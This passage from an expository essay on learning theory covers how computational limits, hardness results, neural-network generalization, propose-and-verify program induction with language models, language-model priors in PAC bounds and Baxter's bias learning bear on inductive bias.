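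A predictor that favors quickly computable data can itself be very slow. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) proved that their variant of Schmidhuber's speed prior can predict sequences from any distribution whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. But the variant takes doubly exponential time to compute, and they show that polynomial time is not enough. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2^n) exceeds 10^300 at n = 10. If the sequence itself is computable in polynomial time, they give an exponential upper bound on the variant's computation time and a smaller one for Schmidhuber's original.

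It is also unclear why such data should be more common in the world. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that the speed prior is a reasonable way to turn resource limits into prior probabilities, and that no physical evidence rules out a finite program for the history of the universe. But such a program could be very slow, so the lack of contrary evidence supports the assumption that the world is computable more than the assumption that it can be computed quickly.

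### The cost of enumeration

Even if every candidate runs quickly, there may be too many to try. Singhal and colleagues consider programs written with an alphabet of 128 symbols. The Python code "return x%2", which tests whether a number is odd, is ten symbols long. There are 128^10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 strings of this length, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 37,000 years to test them all.

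Singhal and colleagues use a program-length version of the earlier bound for ordered lists of hypotheses. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a target of 10 symbols requires 1,169 examples and a target of 20 symbols requires 2,167. The number of examples nearly doubles, while the number of candidates increases by a factor of 10^21.

A cleverer method might avoid enumeration, and nobody has proved that none exists. Checking a proposed program against the sample takes only polynomial time, and problems whose solutions can be checked this quickly make up the class NP. If P = NP, then the solutions can also be found in polynomial time, and a learner could efficiently find the shortest fast program that fits any sample. Any proof that such learning is infeasible must therefore assume at least that P ≠ NP, and the existing proofs assume more.

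### Short, fast rules that are infeasible to learn

Cryptography supplies rules of this kind. A pseudorandom function consists of a public algorithm and a secret key. Anyone with the key can label an input quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish the function from one whose labels come from coin tosses, even if it can obtain the labels of inputs it selects.

Suppose an efficient learner could predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance. Someone could then tell whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or random by training the learner on examples of it and testing the resulting rule on new inputs. The rule would be right about half the time if the function were random, and more often if it were pseudorandom. Since no efficient method can make this distinction, no such learner exists. The argument holds however the learner represents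 its rule, so choosing another hypothesis class doesn't help.

The examples contain enough information. If the key has 128 bits, the class has 2^128 rules, and 1,867 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence. But ERM would have to try the keys one by one, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion keys per second.

The assumption is that pseudorandom functions exist, which is standard in cryptography but unproven. Hirahara notes that Valiant recognized in his 1984 paper that cryptographic assumptions make some learning infeasible. In an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the labels depended on SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, and the two labels were equally common. Every method they tried got between 44% and 54% of the test labels right.

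Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that learning is infeasible even for some much simpler classes, including Boolean formulas and finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. They assumed that problems such as factoring large numbers and breaking the RSA cipher are hard. In a public-key cipher like RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, so an attacker can encrypt any number of random bits and pair each ciphertext with its original bit. These pairs are labeled examples of the decryption rule, which is short and fast to compute with the private key. A learner that could generalize from them would break the cipher.

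Learning can be hard even without strange inputs like ciphertexts. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) prove that shallow neural networks of a standard type are hard to learn even if the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Their proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These turn a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few bits of the original string.

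### Hirahara's result on short programs

Hirahara relies on a weaker assumption, that some problems in NP have no efficient randomized algorithm. He studies a problem that Ker-I Ko formulated around 1990, which is to decide whether some program within a given time limit and size limit fits all of a given set of labeled examples. Ko showed that this problem cannot be proved NP-hard by the most common style of proof in complexity theory, which would remain valid if every program could consult the same arbitrary oracle. Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard by using a different kind of proof.

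His theorem concerns two cases. In one, a polynomial-time program of size s labels every example correctly. In the other, no program does noticeably better than a coin toss, even if it is somewhat longer than s and has unlimited running time. A polynomial-time method that could always distinguish the two would yield efficient randomized algorithms for every problem in NP.

The difficulty comes from the requirement that the program be short. In the first case, the correct rule is a parity, which picks out some of the input bits and tests whether an odd number of them are 1. Each example gives a linear equation about which bits the rule uses, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, quickly finds a rule that fits. But deciding whether a short program can express such a rule is NP-hard.

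Hirahara's theorem therefore applies to learners that must output a program close to the shortest possible, and doesn't rule out an efficient learner that may output any fast rule. For learners of the second kind, hardness proofs still rely on cryptography or on the assumption that certain problems are hard on typical inputs. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that one common type of reduction can't replace these assumptions with NP-hardness unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2021 that if NP problems were easy on typical inputs, efficient PAC learning would be possible whenever a small circuit can generate the example inputs.

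Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since strengthened a result from the 2022 paper on how hard a related problem is to approximate. The new approximation factor is nearly the best possible under a standard assumption.

These are all worst-case results, because they rule out a learner that succeeds on every rule in a class. NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances are hard. The argument from pseudorandom functions is stronger in one respect, since an efficient learner must fail for nearly all keys, even on uniformly random inputs. But cryptographers designed those functions to hide their pattern, and a rule for diagnosing a disease need not be as hard to learn. Goldberg and colleagues likewise point out that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms.

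The results show that limits on length and running time are not enough to make a class feasible to learn. A designer who wants an efficient learner must restrict the class further or use some other property of the problem.

### Trading data for computation

Parities also show how more data can make up for limited computing power. Suppose each input is 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether an odd number of the bits in ten hidden positions are 1. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the positions.

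Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 51 examples, there is a 99% chance that only the correct one remains. But finding it by enumeration may require checking 17 trillion candidates.

Gaussian elimination does not use the fact that the parity depends on exactly ten positions, so it allows for all 2^100 parities. It needs about 107 examples for the same confidence, but only about a million elementary operations. Roughly doubling the data therefore reduces the computation by a factor of more than ten million.

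A small class needs few examples but may be hard to search. A larger class that contains it needs more examples, but it may have a structure that makes the search easy. In this example the structure is linear algebra. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the equations become inconsistent, and no efficient method is known for large numbers of bits.

Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a neural network in steps, each in a direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples. Each step depends on the examples mainly through averages. To study methods of this kind, Kearns introduced the statistical-query model, in which a learner has no access to individual examples and can only query approximate averages over the distribution.

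Such a learner can barely detect parities. For any function of the input with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with the N possible parities add up to at most 1, so on average they are at most 1/N. Most averages the learner can measure are therefore nearly the same whichever parity is the target, so it learns almost nothing from them about how to improve.

Singhal and colleagues derive a bound for one form of gradient training. In each step, the method changes a single parameter, using fresh examples and a gradient rounded to b bits for each example. To reach an error of at most 25% with probability at least 5/6 for every target, it needs on the order of

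√N / 2^b

examples or more. For ten hidden positions among 100 bits, √N is about 4.2 million, although 51 examples contain enough information to identify the target.

The bound depends heavily on precision. Ignoring a constant factor, it is about 2 million examples at one bit of precision but only 63 at 16 bits, which is too few to be informative. The bound is much stronger for larger parities: with 50 hidden positions among 100 bits, N is about 10^29, and the bound is still almost 5 billion examples at 16 bits of precision.

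Singhal and colleagues trained a language model with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of the ten-position problem. It labeled every training example correctly but only 50.7% of the test examples. Their program-length bound implies that, with near certainty, any program that fit the same training data and was as short as the true rule would be at least 99.5% accurate. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, since ordinary training doesn't follow its assumptions exactly, but it shows the same failure. Singhal and colleagues respond by using a language model to propose programs, which they then run and check.

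### Assuming that nature runs in bounded time

One could also limit the running time of the process that generates the inputs. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit in place of the assumption that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution.

In their model, a learner receives R inputs one at a time and predicts each label before being given the correct one. The inputs may depend on each other in any way, but the labels come from a fixed rule in a class of VC dimension d.

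With no limit on how the inputs arise, even thresholds are impossible to learn. Suppose the threshold is chosen at random, and an opponent who knows it always presents the midpoint of the range in which it could still lie. Each label is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the learner is wrong about half the time, however many rounds there are. But to do this for R rounds, the opponent needs the threshold to about R binary places. If the opponent is a computer program, it must contain those digits, so its length must grow with the number of rounds, and a program of fixed length can't continue indefinitely.

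Voitovych and colleagues build a simulator that runs random programs for a limited time and favors short ones, much as Solomonoff's prior does without the time limit. If the real inputs come from a K-bit program that runs within the time limit, the simulator produces any sequence of inputs with a probability at least about 2^(−K)/K² times the true one.

The learner draws many inputs from the simulator and lists every way its class can label them. It trains a rule on each labeling. During the game, it chooses among these rules at random, favoring those with better records. At least one rule is likely to agree closely with the target on the real inputs, because the simulator covers the process that generates those inputs.

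The expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of

d log R + d · K² · 2^K.

For any fixed process, the second term doesn't grow with R, so the share of mistakes goes to zero. The learner only needs to know a bound on the process's running time. This considerably extends PAC learning.

In practice, the guarantee is very weak. Before constants, the second term is about 420 million times d for K = 20 and exceeds 10^300 for K = 1,000. The running time is polynomial in R^d and in the time limit for nature, so it grows quickly with the VC dimension. This running time also assumes that the learner has a routine for finding a rule in its class that fits given labels.

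Voitovych and colleagues mention another version that reduces the bound to the order of d log R + dK mistakes. With K = 1,000, this is a few thousand mistakes for a class like axis-aligned rectangles, whose VC dimension is 4. But the running time is exponential in R, so reducing the number of mistakes again requires more computation.

A simulator that could continue the actual sequence from any point would allow a more efficient method. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can do this for the universal simulator, but it can be done for some more specific processes, such as a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state plus random noise. For these processes, Voitovych and colleagues obtain useful guarantees even if no rule in the class is perfect, given a routine that finds the best-fitting rule.

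Assuming that nature is computationally bounded doesn't determine the hypothesis class, because the assumption restricts only the inputs. Someone still has to supply a class of finite VC dimension that contains the true rule. The model's assumptions also rule out any effect of the learner's predictions on the inputs or the rule, so Kelly's objection about beliefs that change the world still applies.

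### Observing how long a computation takes

The learner can also get information about running time from the process it observes. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) uses a model that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The learner receives input-output pairs in any order, with every input appearing eventually, and proposes a program after each pair. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always proposes the same correct program.

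Gold proved that no algorithm can learn all computable functions in this sense. Papazov and Flammarion show that an algorithm can learn any class of functions with a known form of time limit, such as all polynomial-time functions. The algorithm tries machines in order of size and rejects any that gives a wrong answer or exceeds its time limit.

In the next result, the learner needs no known limit on running time, but with each output it receives an upper bound on how long the computation took, correct up to a constant factor. For example, a robot could type an input into a terminal and time the response. These bounds are enough to learn every computable function, including functions whose programs never halt on some inputs. If the target may run on any kind of physical machine, the proof assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate that machine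 without too much slowdown. The proof doesn't need this assumption if the target is itself a Turing machine.

The observed times help because the learner no longer has to wait indefinitely for a candidate program to finish. If the candidate takes much longer than the observed computation did, the learner can move on to another.

The method still uses enumeration, and its running time grows more than exponentially with the size of the target machine. A Turing machine with ten states and three symbols is small, but there are about 4 × 10^58 of them.

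The learner also can't tell when it has found the right program. Papazov and Flammarion consider sets of examples that are enough to determine the correct answer, whatever other examples the learner has seen. They prove that, for any learning algorithm, no program can compute such sets from the target, even if the machines run in linear time and the learner observes every step on the machine's tape.

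Two fast programs can agree on all inputs up to an enormous length and then differ. For example, a linear-time program can simulate another program for as many steps as the input has symbols, and change its answer if the simulated program halts. No general method can determine how long an input must be to show whether the simulated program ever halts. PAC learning avoids the problem because it allows a rule to be wrong on such inputs as long as they are rare.

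## The view that training can supply the bias

Neural networks do well on many problems for which nobody has written down a suitable hypothesis class or found a short program. Some researchers conclude that nobody needs to, because training supplies the bias. One form of the claim is that networks favor simple functions whatever the problem. The other is that a machine can learn a bias from earlier data and apply it to new problems.

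### Networks that can memorize noise

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers used in those calculations. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples. Bounds based on the capacity of the class then give no useful guarantee, yet many of these networks generalize well.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how serious the problem is. They gave random labels to all 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then trained the same networks with the same settings.

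A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, learned every training label, whether the labels were true or random. It had about 1.65 million parameters, and the run with true labels used none of the standard explicit techniques against overfitting. The network got 85.75% of the test images right after training on the true labels, but only 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve, after training on the random ones. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a bigger network learned 95.2% of a million random labels in 1,000 categories. The CIFAR10 networks could also fit images made of pure noise.

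Both CIFAR10 runs used the same hypothesis class, the same learning method and the same number of examples. In the second run, the training error was zero and the test error was about 90%. Any bound that depends only on the class, the method and the number of examples must allow for a gap this large, so it can't explain the much smaller gap in the first run.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it doesn't help to suppose that training effectively uses only a small, simple part of the class. If it did, the training error would be close to the true error. The true error on random labels is bound to be high, so the training error would be high too, but the network fit the random labels almost perfectly.

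Zhang and colleagues prove that even a fairly small network, with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters, can fit any labeling of n different points with d coordinates each. They first choose a direction along which all n points have different positions, which takes d parameters. They then give each point its own hidden unit, with a threshold that switches the unit on just before that point, which takes n more. The remaining n parameters are the weights on the units' outputs. These can be set in order along the line, so that each weight corrects whatever the earlier units give at its own point. For 50,000 images with 3,072 color values each, this takes 103,072 parameters.

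Many functions in the class therefore fit the training data, and the bias lies in which of them training selects. Zhang and colleagues point to the usual training method, gradient descent on small random batches of examples. In a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If training reaches a perfect fit, that fit has the smallest weights of all perfect fits, even without an explicit penalty on large weights.

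In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) think the network's design matters more than the training method. They cite experiments in which networks generalized well after training on all the data at once, or without gradients. In their view, functions that generalize take up more of the space of possible parameters in a well-designed network, so almost any training method will tend to find one.

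Other results from the random-label experiment support them. A fully connected network with 1.74 million parameters, whose design takes no account of which pixels are next to each other, also fit the true labels perfectly. It classified only 52.4% of the test images correctly, 33 percentage points below the convolutional network. Both networks had enough capacity to memorize the training set, but the same kind of training produced a much better function in the convolutional one. Its design reflects people's knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image, so to this extent the bias came from knowledge of the problem rather than from training.

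### Compressing real labels

The description-length bound can distinguish the two runs because it depends on the hypothesis the learner selects. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten categories, so almost every labeling takes about 166,000 bits to describe, even given the images. A network that reproduces random labels can't have a description much shorter than that, but a network that fits the true labels may.

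Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using networks to compress labels. Suppose two people have the same images, but only one has the labels. If they share a classifier that assigns a probability to every possible label, the first person can send a true label at a cost of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave it. For example, a label with probability 0.9 costs only about 0.15 bits. The classifier itself also has to be sent, so for n labels the average cost satisfies

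K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n.

K(Y|X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the inputs, K(p) is that of the classifier, CE is the average of −ln p over the true labels, and c is a small constant.

Listing every parameter of a network would take far too many bits. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used a method that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. Training adjusts only 2,000 to 5,000 numbers for an image network, and each number sets how far all the parameters move together in a fixed random direction. The method then rounds the numbers to store them in few bits. The code for the network and the decoder takes about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits.

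Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 numbers take four bits each and that the classifier gives each true label a probability of 0.7. The labels then take about 26,000 bits, the numbers 20,000 and the code 20,000. The total is 66,000 bits, much less than the 166,000 needed to list the labels directly. In the experiments, the networks compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets to well below the size of a direct list.

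The inputs are compressible too. An ordinary compression program reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the data. Shuffling changed only the order of the data, so the difference must come from structure in the text.

These results show that the datasets are not uniformly random, though few people believed they were. They are weaker evidence about learning problems in general, because a dataset is more likely to become a benchmark if some method can learn it. Goldblum and colleagues accept that their findings may not hold for all datasets.

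### Image networks applied to tables

A stronger test is whether a single bias works in unrelated fields. Goldblum and colleagues took tabular data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Neighboring pixels were unrelated, so the network's built-in assumptions about images were useless or harmful.

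The networks still did well on the test data. Their description-length bounds were close to their actual test errors, so the simplicity of the trained networks was enough to explain most of their performance.

This is good evidence that the network's usefulness isn't limited to images. It's less clear that ordinary training would find functions this simple, because the compression method forces simplicity by letting training adjust at most a few thousand numbers. The bound applies to the compressed network, and an ordinary network trained on the same table could be more complicated. The bound also doesn't predict success in advance, since it becomes useful only after training has found a compressible network that fits the data. It doesn't explain why such a network exists for these tables.

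The same kind of bound is much harder to apply to a large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take 2.8 trillion bits to describe at 16 bits each. For a yes-or-no task, the description-length bound would guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss only with almost 4 trillion independent examples, even if the model made no mistakes on the training data. Successive words in a document also aren't independent draws. A useful bound therefore requires a much shorter description of the model and a proof that allows for dependent data.

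### Simple sequences from trained and untrained models

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models assign higher probabilities to simpler sequences. They generated the sequences with formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it.

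The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the sequence's complexity increased, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The largest version gave simple sequences higher probabilities than a much smaller version did. But GPT-3's training text contains many simple number sequences, so these results don't show whether the preference for simplicity comes from the model's design or its data.

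To separate the two, they generated sequences of 100 binary symbols with randomly initialized versions of GPT-2. Here, a sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium, untrained | 97.99 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
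| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The average for untrained models is only about 0.36 lower than for uniform randomness, although with 100,000 sequences from each source this difference is statistically certain. Training lowers the average by another 37 to 52, so on this measure, nearly all of the preference for simplicity comes from the training data.

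But the averages may understate the untrained models' bias. If a source produced a constant sequence once in every 270 attempts and a uniformly random one otherwise, its average would also be about 0.36 lower, even though it would produce constant sequences more than 10^27 times as often as a uniformly random source. In a separate test with sequences of ten symbols, the untrained models produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones. The bias therefore exists before training, but repetition is a very limited kind of simplicity.

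Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Mingard and colleagues that fully connected networks with yes-or-no inputs are biased towards low-entropy functions, meaning those that give most inputs the same label. A function of 20 bits that labels only 1% of its inputs 1 can always be described in about 85,000 bits, compared with about a million for a typical function. But a very short program can also compute a high-entropy function. A parity function, for example, has the highest possible entropy because it labels exactly half of its inputs 1.

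Gradient training failed on parities in the previous section, and this is therefore important evidence against the broad form of the claim. If the network had favored short programs, it would have found the rule. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, does a limited amount of computation for each input and so can't carry out many simple algorithms. Networks have a bias towards some kinds of simplicity, and these suit many common datasets.

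A designer can also add such a preference deliberately. Goldblum and colleagues combined GoogLeNet, a small image network, with a larger one called Swin, and added a penalty for relying on the larger network. GoogLeNet alone reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 69.8% on ImageNet, while Swin alone reached 74.7% and 83.6%. The combination reached 93.8% and 83.2%, nearly matching the better network on each. This removed the need to choose a network for each dataset, but the researchers still had to choose the two networks and decide which counted as simpler.

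### A language model that proposes programs

If a network's built-in bias isn't enough, it may be possible to learn a better one. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and code, including many programs that people found useful. Singhal and colleagues' method, LLM-PV ("propose and verify"), uses what the model learned from this training to avoid searching through every program.

The method splits 200 labeled examples into two halves. A language model receives only the first 100 and proposes a short Python program that might explain them. It does this up to five times. The method runs each valid program on the other 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. It never adjusts the language model's parameters or tells the model how earlier proposals did on the second half.

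Singhal and colleagues tested LLM-PV on 13 rules. Most inputs were 100-bit strings, and each class contained half of the examples, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. They also trained three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the same 200 examples, both from scratch and starting from the pretrained versions (fine-tuning). GPT-5-Thinking, a larger model, received all 200 examples and labeled new inputs directly. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and its first two columns show the best of the three smaller models. LLM-PV uses GPT-5-Thinking here, and "tools" means the model could run code while working on its answer.

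| Rule | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Direct labeling, with tools | LLM-PV, no tools | LLM-PV, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 52.2 | 51.2 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first half | 50.6 | 51.3 | 88.0 | 51.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 random positions | 54.3 | 51.0 | 75.0 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 random positions | 51.3 | 50.7 | 79.0 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Contains a fixed pattern (1) | 51.5 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 78.4 | 100 |
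| Contains a fixed pattern (2) | 55.1 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 64.7 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 51.6 | 49.7 | 91.0 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets of two types | 51.5 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Parity after a cellular automaton step | 50.2 | 50.8 | 46.0 | 50.2 | 100 |
| Prime number | 58.8 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Prime after adding 47 | 56.0 | 60.3 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 80.6 |
| Graph with many separate parts | 54.7 | 65.7 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 96.9 |
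| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

LLM-PV with tools got 100% on ten of the 13 rules. Standard methods such as random forests and support vector machines were near chance on most of the rules, though one method that evolves logical formulas reached 87.1% on palindromes. Two systems in which GPT-5-Thinking built and trained conventional predictors also did poorly, so a strong model with tools wasn't enough unless it looked for a program.

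When Singhal and colleagues used 10-bit examples and tested on inputs of up to 100 bits, the trained networks' accuracy fell towards 50%, while LLM-PV often found programs that worked at any length.

The same model did much worse without the tools, finding only one of the 13 rules exactly. With them, it could write code, test ideas on the first 100 examples and revise those ideas before making a proposal, so its five proposals may be the result of a much longer search. Three weaker open models without tools scored near chance on most of the rules, although two found the parity of all bits.

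The guarantee for the selected program doesn't require trust in the language model, because each proposal is complete before the method uses the second half of the examples. A program with an error rate above 5% gets all 100 of these examples right with probability at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With five proposals, the chance that any such program gets all 100 right is below 3%. The language model's bias affects only whether a good program is among the five.

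That chance depends on p, the probability that a single proposal is good. Singhal and colleagues show that when p is small, about ln(2/δ)/p proposals are enough for confidence 1 − δ. A model with p = 1/1,000 would need about 3,700 proposals for 95% confidence, which is feasible. Picking strings at random would take about as many attempts as enumeration. For a 95% chance of at least one good program in five attempts, p must be at least 0.45, so success would depend almost entirely on the language model rather than on repeated sampling.

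### Whether pretraining had already supplied the rules

Most of these rules, such as parities, palindromes, balanced brackets and prime numbers, are familiar from many programming exercises. When GPT-5-Thinking learned to recognize primes, it tried rules based on the last digit and the sum of the digits, then looked at remainders, and finally used the Miller–Rabin test, a well-known primality test for large numbers. It recognized the concept from the examples and recalled an existing algorithm.

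But recalling a finished answer can't explain every result. For the ten-position parity, Singhal and colleagues picked the positions at random from about 17 trillion possible sets, so the model had to work them out from the examples, which it did by solving a system of linear equations. Pretraining had supplied a method for solving this kind of problem and left the positions to be learned from the examples, as a good inductive bias should.

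The rule that adds 47 before testing for a prime is a more direct test. A learner that treats the label as a fact about the number it sees will fail, and this particular rule is unlikely to appear in the training data. Singhal and colleagues take LLM-PV's score of 80.6% as evidence that it isn't just remembering patterns about primes. It averaged 82.5% across five different wordings of the instructions. These are good scores, but the exact rule would have scored 100%. Adding 47 made a familiar rule much harder to find, even though it lengthens the program by only a few characters.

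Familiarity with a function isn't enough to learn it from examples either. Python has a built-in routine for SHA-256, a standard hash function, so a short program can compute its parity. GPT-5-Thinking has almost certainly seen such code, but the examples look random and give no clue about which function produced them. A learner that tried well-known hash functions one by one might have found the rule.

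On five ordinary tabular datasets, LLM-PV did about as well as the standard methods. It was the best on one, with 72.2% against 70.8% for the runner-up, and slightly behind on the others. Singhal and colleagues rescaled and shifted the features so that the model couldn't easily recognize the data. A bias learned from code seems to help most when the answer resembles code that people write.

The figure of 200 examples also leaves out the data that LLM-PV's language model had already learned from. The small networks were trained from scratch on only 200 examples per rule. The comparison shows how valuable the earlier data is, but it doesn't show that a learner can do without it.

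### A prior in place of description length

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, put the language model's bias directly into a PAC bound. Let p⁰(f) be the probability that the model gives to program f before the learner draws its N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that agrees with the target on all of them satisfies

error(f) ≤ (ln(1/p⁰(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N.

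The proof again applies the union bound with unequal shares, but program f's share of the permitted failure probability is now δ · p⁰(f).

If p⁰(f) is 2^(−|f|), then ln(1/p⁰(f)) is |f| ln 2, and the bound depends on description length as before. A language model can reduce the number of examples needed to learn a program by giving it a higher probability. At seven bits per character, a 60-character Python program takes 420 bits to describe, so the bound requires about 5,900 examples for 5% error with 99% confidence. If a language model gives the same program a probability of 2^(−40), about 650 examples are enough.

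The bound holds for any prior chosen independently of the sample, but it is useless if the prior gives the right program a tiny probability. If the model's training data contained the labeled examples, the model's probabilities would already depend on them and the proof would fail.

Chan and Cotterell use the prior to choose examples as well. Their learner considers a set of programs sampled from a language model and selects the input whose label is expected to tell it the most about which program is right. It asks for the answer, discards the programs that got it wrong and continues until one group of programs that agree on all N inputs has more than half of the remaining probability. If each answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits of information and the target's group starts with probability P of at most 1/2, the number of questions is at most

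(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2P)) + 1,

rounded down. For P = 1/2,048 and γ = 1, this is 11 questions, because each answer at least doubles the target's share of the remaining probability.

However, the learner stops at the wrong program exactly when a wrong group starts with more probability than the target's group and agrees with every answer received.

Chan and Cotterell tested six language models on 1,114 Python functions from public collections, with the functions' names removed. A learner could see at most 30 examples, including 10 at the start. One model, Olmo3-7B, reached 11.3% accuracy when it chose its own questions and 33.2% with their method. The highest accuracy of any model was 41.5%, and one model did worse with the new method than without it.

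One reason was that the language models were overconfident. The group of programs with the highest prior probability was the right one far less often than that probability implied. Chan and Cotterell note that the test functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the models might be better calibrated for other functions. Even so, a learner with a strong inherited prior may stop searching before the data can correct it.

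### Learning a bias needs a bias

The language model's bias came from training on earlier data, and that training had its own bias. Learning the bias seems only to move the problem from single tasks to the relation between tasks, because a learner that uses past tasks to choose a hypothesis class has to assume that they resemble the new ones in some particular way. If every combination of tasks were equally likely, past tasks would give no information about the next one, just as the labels of some inputs give no information about the rest in the no-free-lunch theorem.

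Jonathan Baxter worked out a formal reply in the 1990s. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), he observes that the problem of learning a bias can't be formulated in the ordinary PAC model. The ideal bias for a single task is a hypothesis class containing only the right answer, and finding that class is the same as learning the task. Learning a bias becomes a separate problem only when the same bias has to work for many tasks, including ones the learner hasn't met yet.

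In his model, each task is a distribution P over labeled examples, and the tasks come from a distribution Q, which he calls the environment. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis classes instead of a single class. It receives examples from n tasks and looks for a class in the family that contains a good rule for each of them. It succeeds if the class also contains good rules for new tasks from Q.

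For instance, each task might be to distinguish one character, such as "A", from all others. A preprocessing step that corrects for small rotations and shifts would help with all of these tasks. Baxter describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 others.

A finite example shows where the savings come from. Suppose the family contains M classes with K hypotheses each, and one of the classes contains a perfect rule for every task. The learner draws m examples of each of n tasks, and it chooses one class and a rule from it for each task. There are at most M · K^n such choices. If the average error of the n rules is above ε, they fit all the examples with probability at most e^(−εnm). By the union bound, it is enough that

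m ≥ (1/ε) · [ ln K + (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n ].

The ln K term, for choosing a rule, applies to every task, while the ln M term, for choosing the class, is shared among all n tasks. Baxter proves a much more general result of the same form, in which the number of examples needed for each task scales as a + b/n. Here a is the number a learner would need if it already knew the right bias, and b measures the complexity of the family.

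Suppose it takes 2,000 bits to pick a class and another 20 to pick a rule from it, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before. One task alone requires about 28,100 examples. With ten tasks, each requires about 3,060, with 100 tasks about 556, and with 1,000 tasks about 306. Someone who already knew the right class would need about 370 examples to learn a single task with the same confidence. (The figure for 1,000 tasks can be lower because its guarantee covers only their average error.)

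This description fits a neural network that learns many tasks with the same first layers and a separate output layer for each task. The shared layers compute features of the input, and choosing these features takes the most examples. After the network has learned enough tasks, learning a new one requires little more than fitting a new output layer.

The theorem must also guarantee that the chosen class works for tasks the learner hasn't seen, which requires enough tasks as well as enough examples of each. Suppose the learner can tell without error whether a class contains a perfect rule for a task. If a class lacks one for more than 5% of tasks in the environment, the probability that it contains perfect rules for all of n independently drawn tasks is at most 0.95^n. By the union bound, about 27,800 tasks are enough to rule out all such classes in the same example with 99% confidence. The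 calculation is the same as for a finite hypothesis class, with tasks in place of examples and classes in place of hypotheses.

Baxter's result therefore doesn't end the regress, because somebody still has to provide the family of classes, and it has to contain one that suits the environment. But the result shows that moving up a level can be worthwhile. A family can be far too large for learning any single task and still be manageable when the examples needed to choose a class are spread over thousands of tasks. The assumption built into the family can then be much weaker than the bias the learner ends up with. Something similar may be true of the newborn rats that already connect taste with illness, since natural selection had acted on their ancestors' biases over a huge number of generations.

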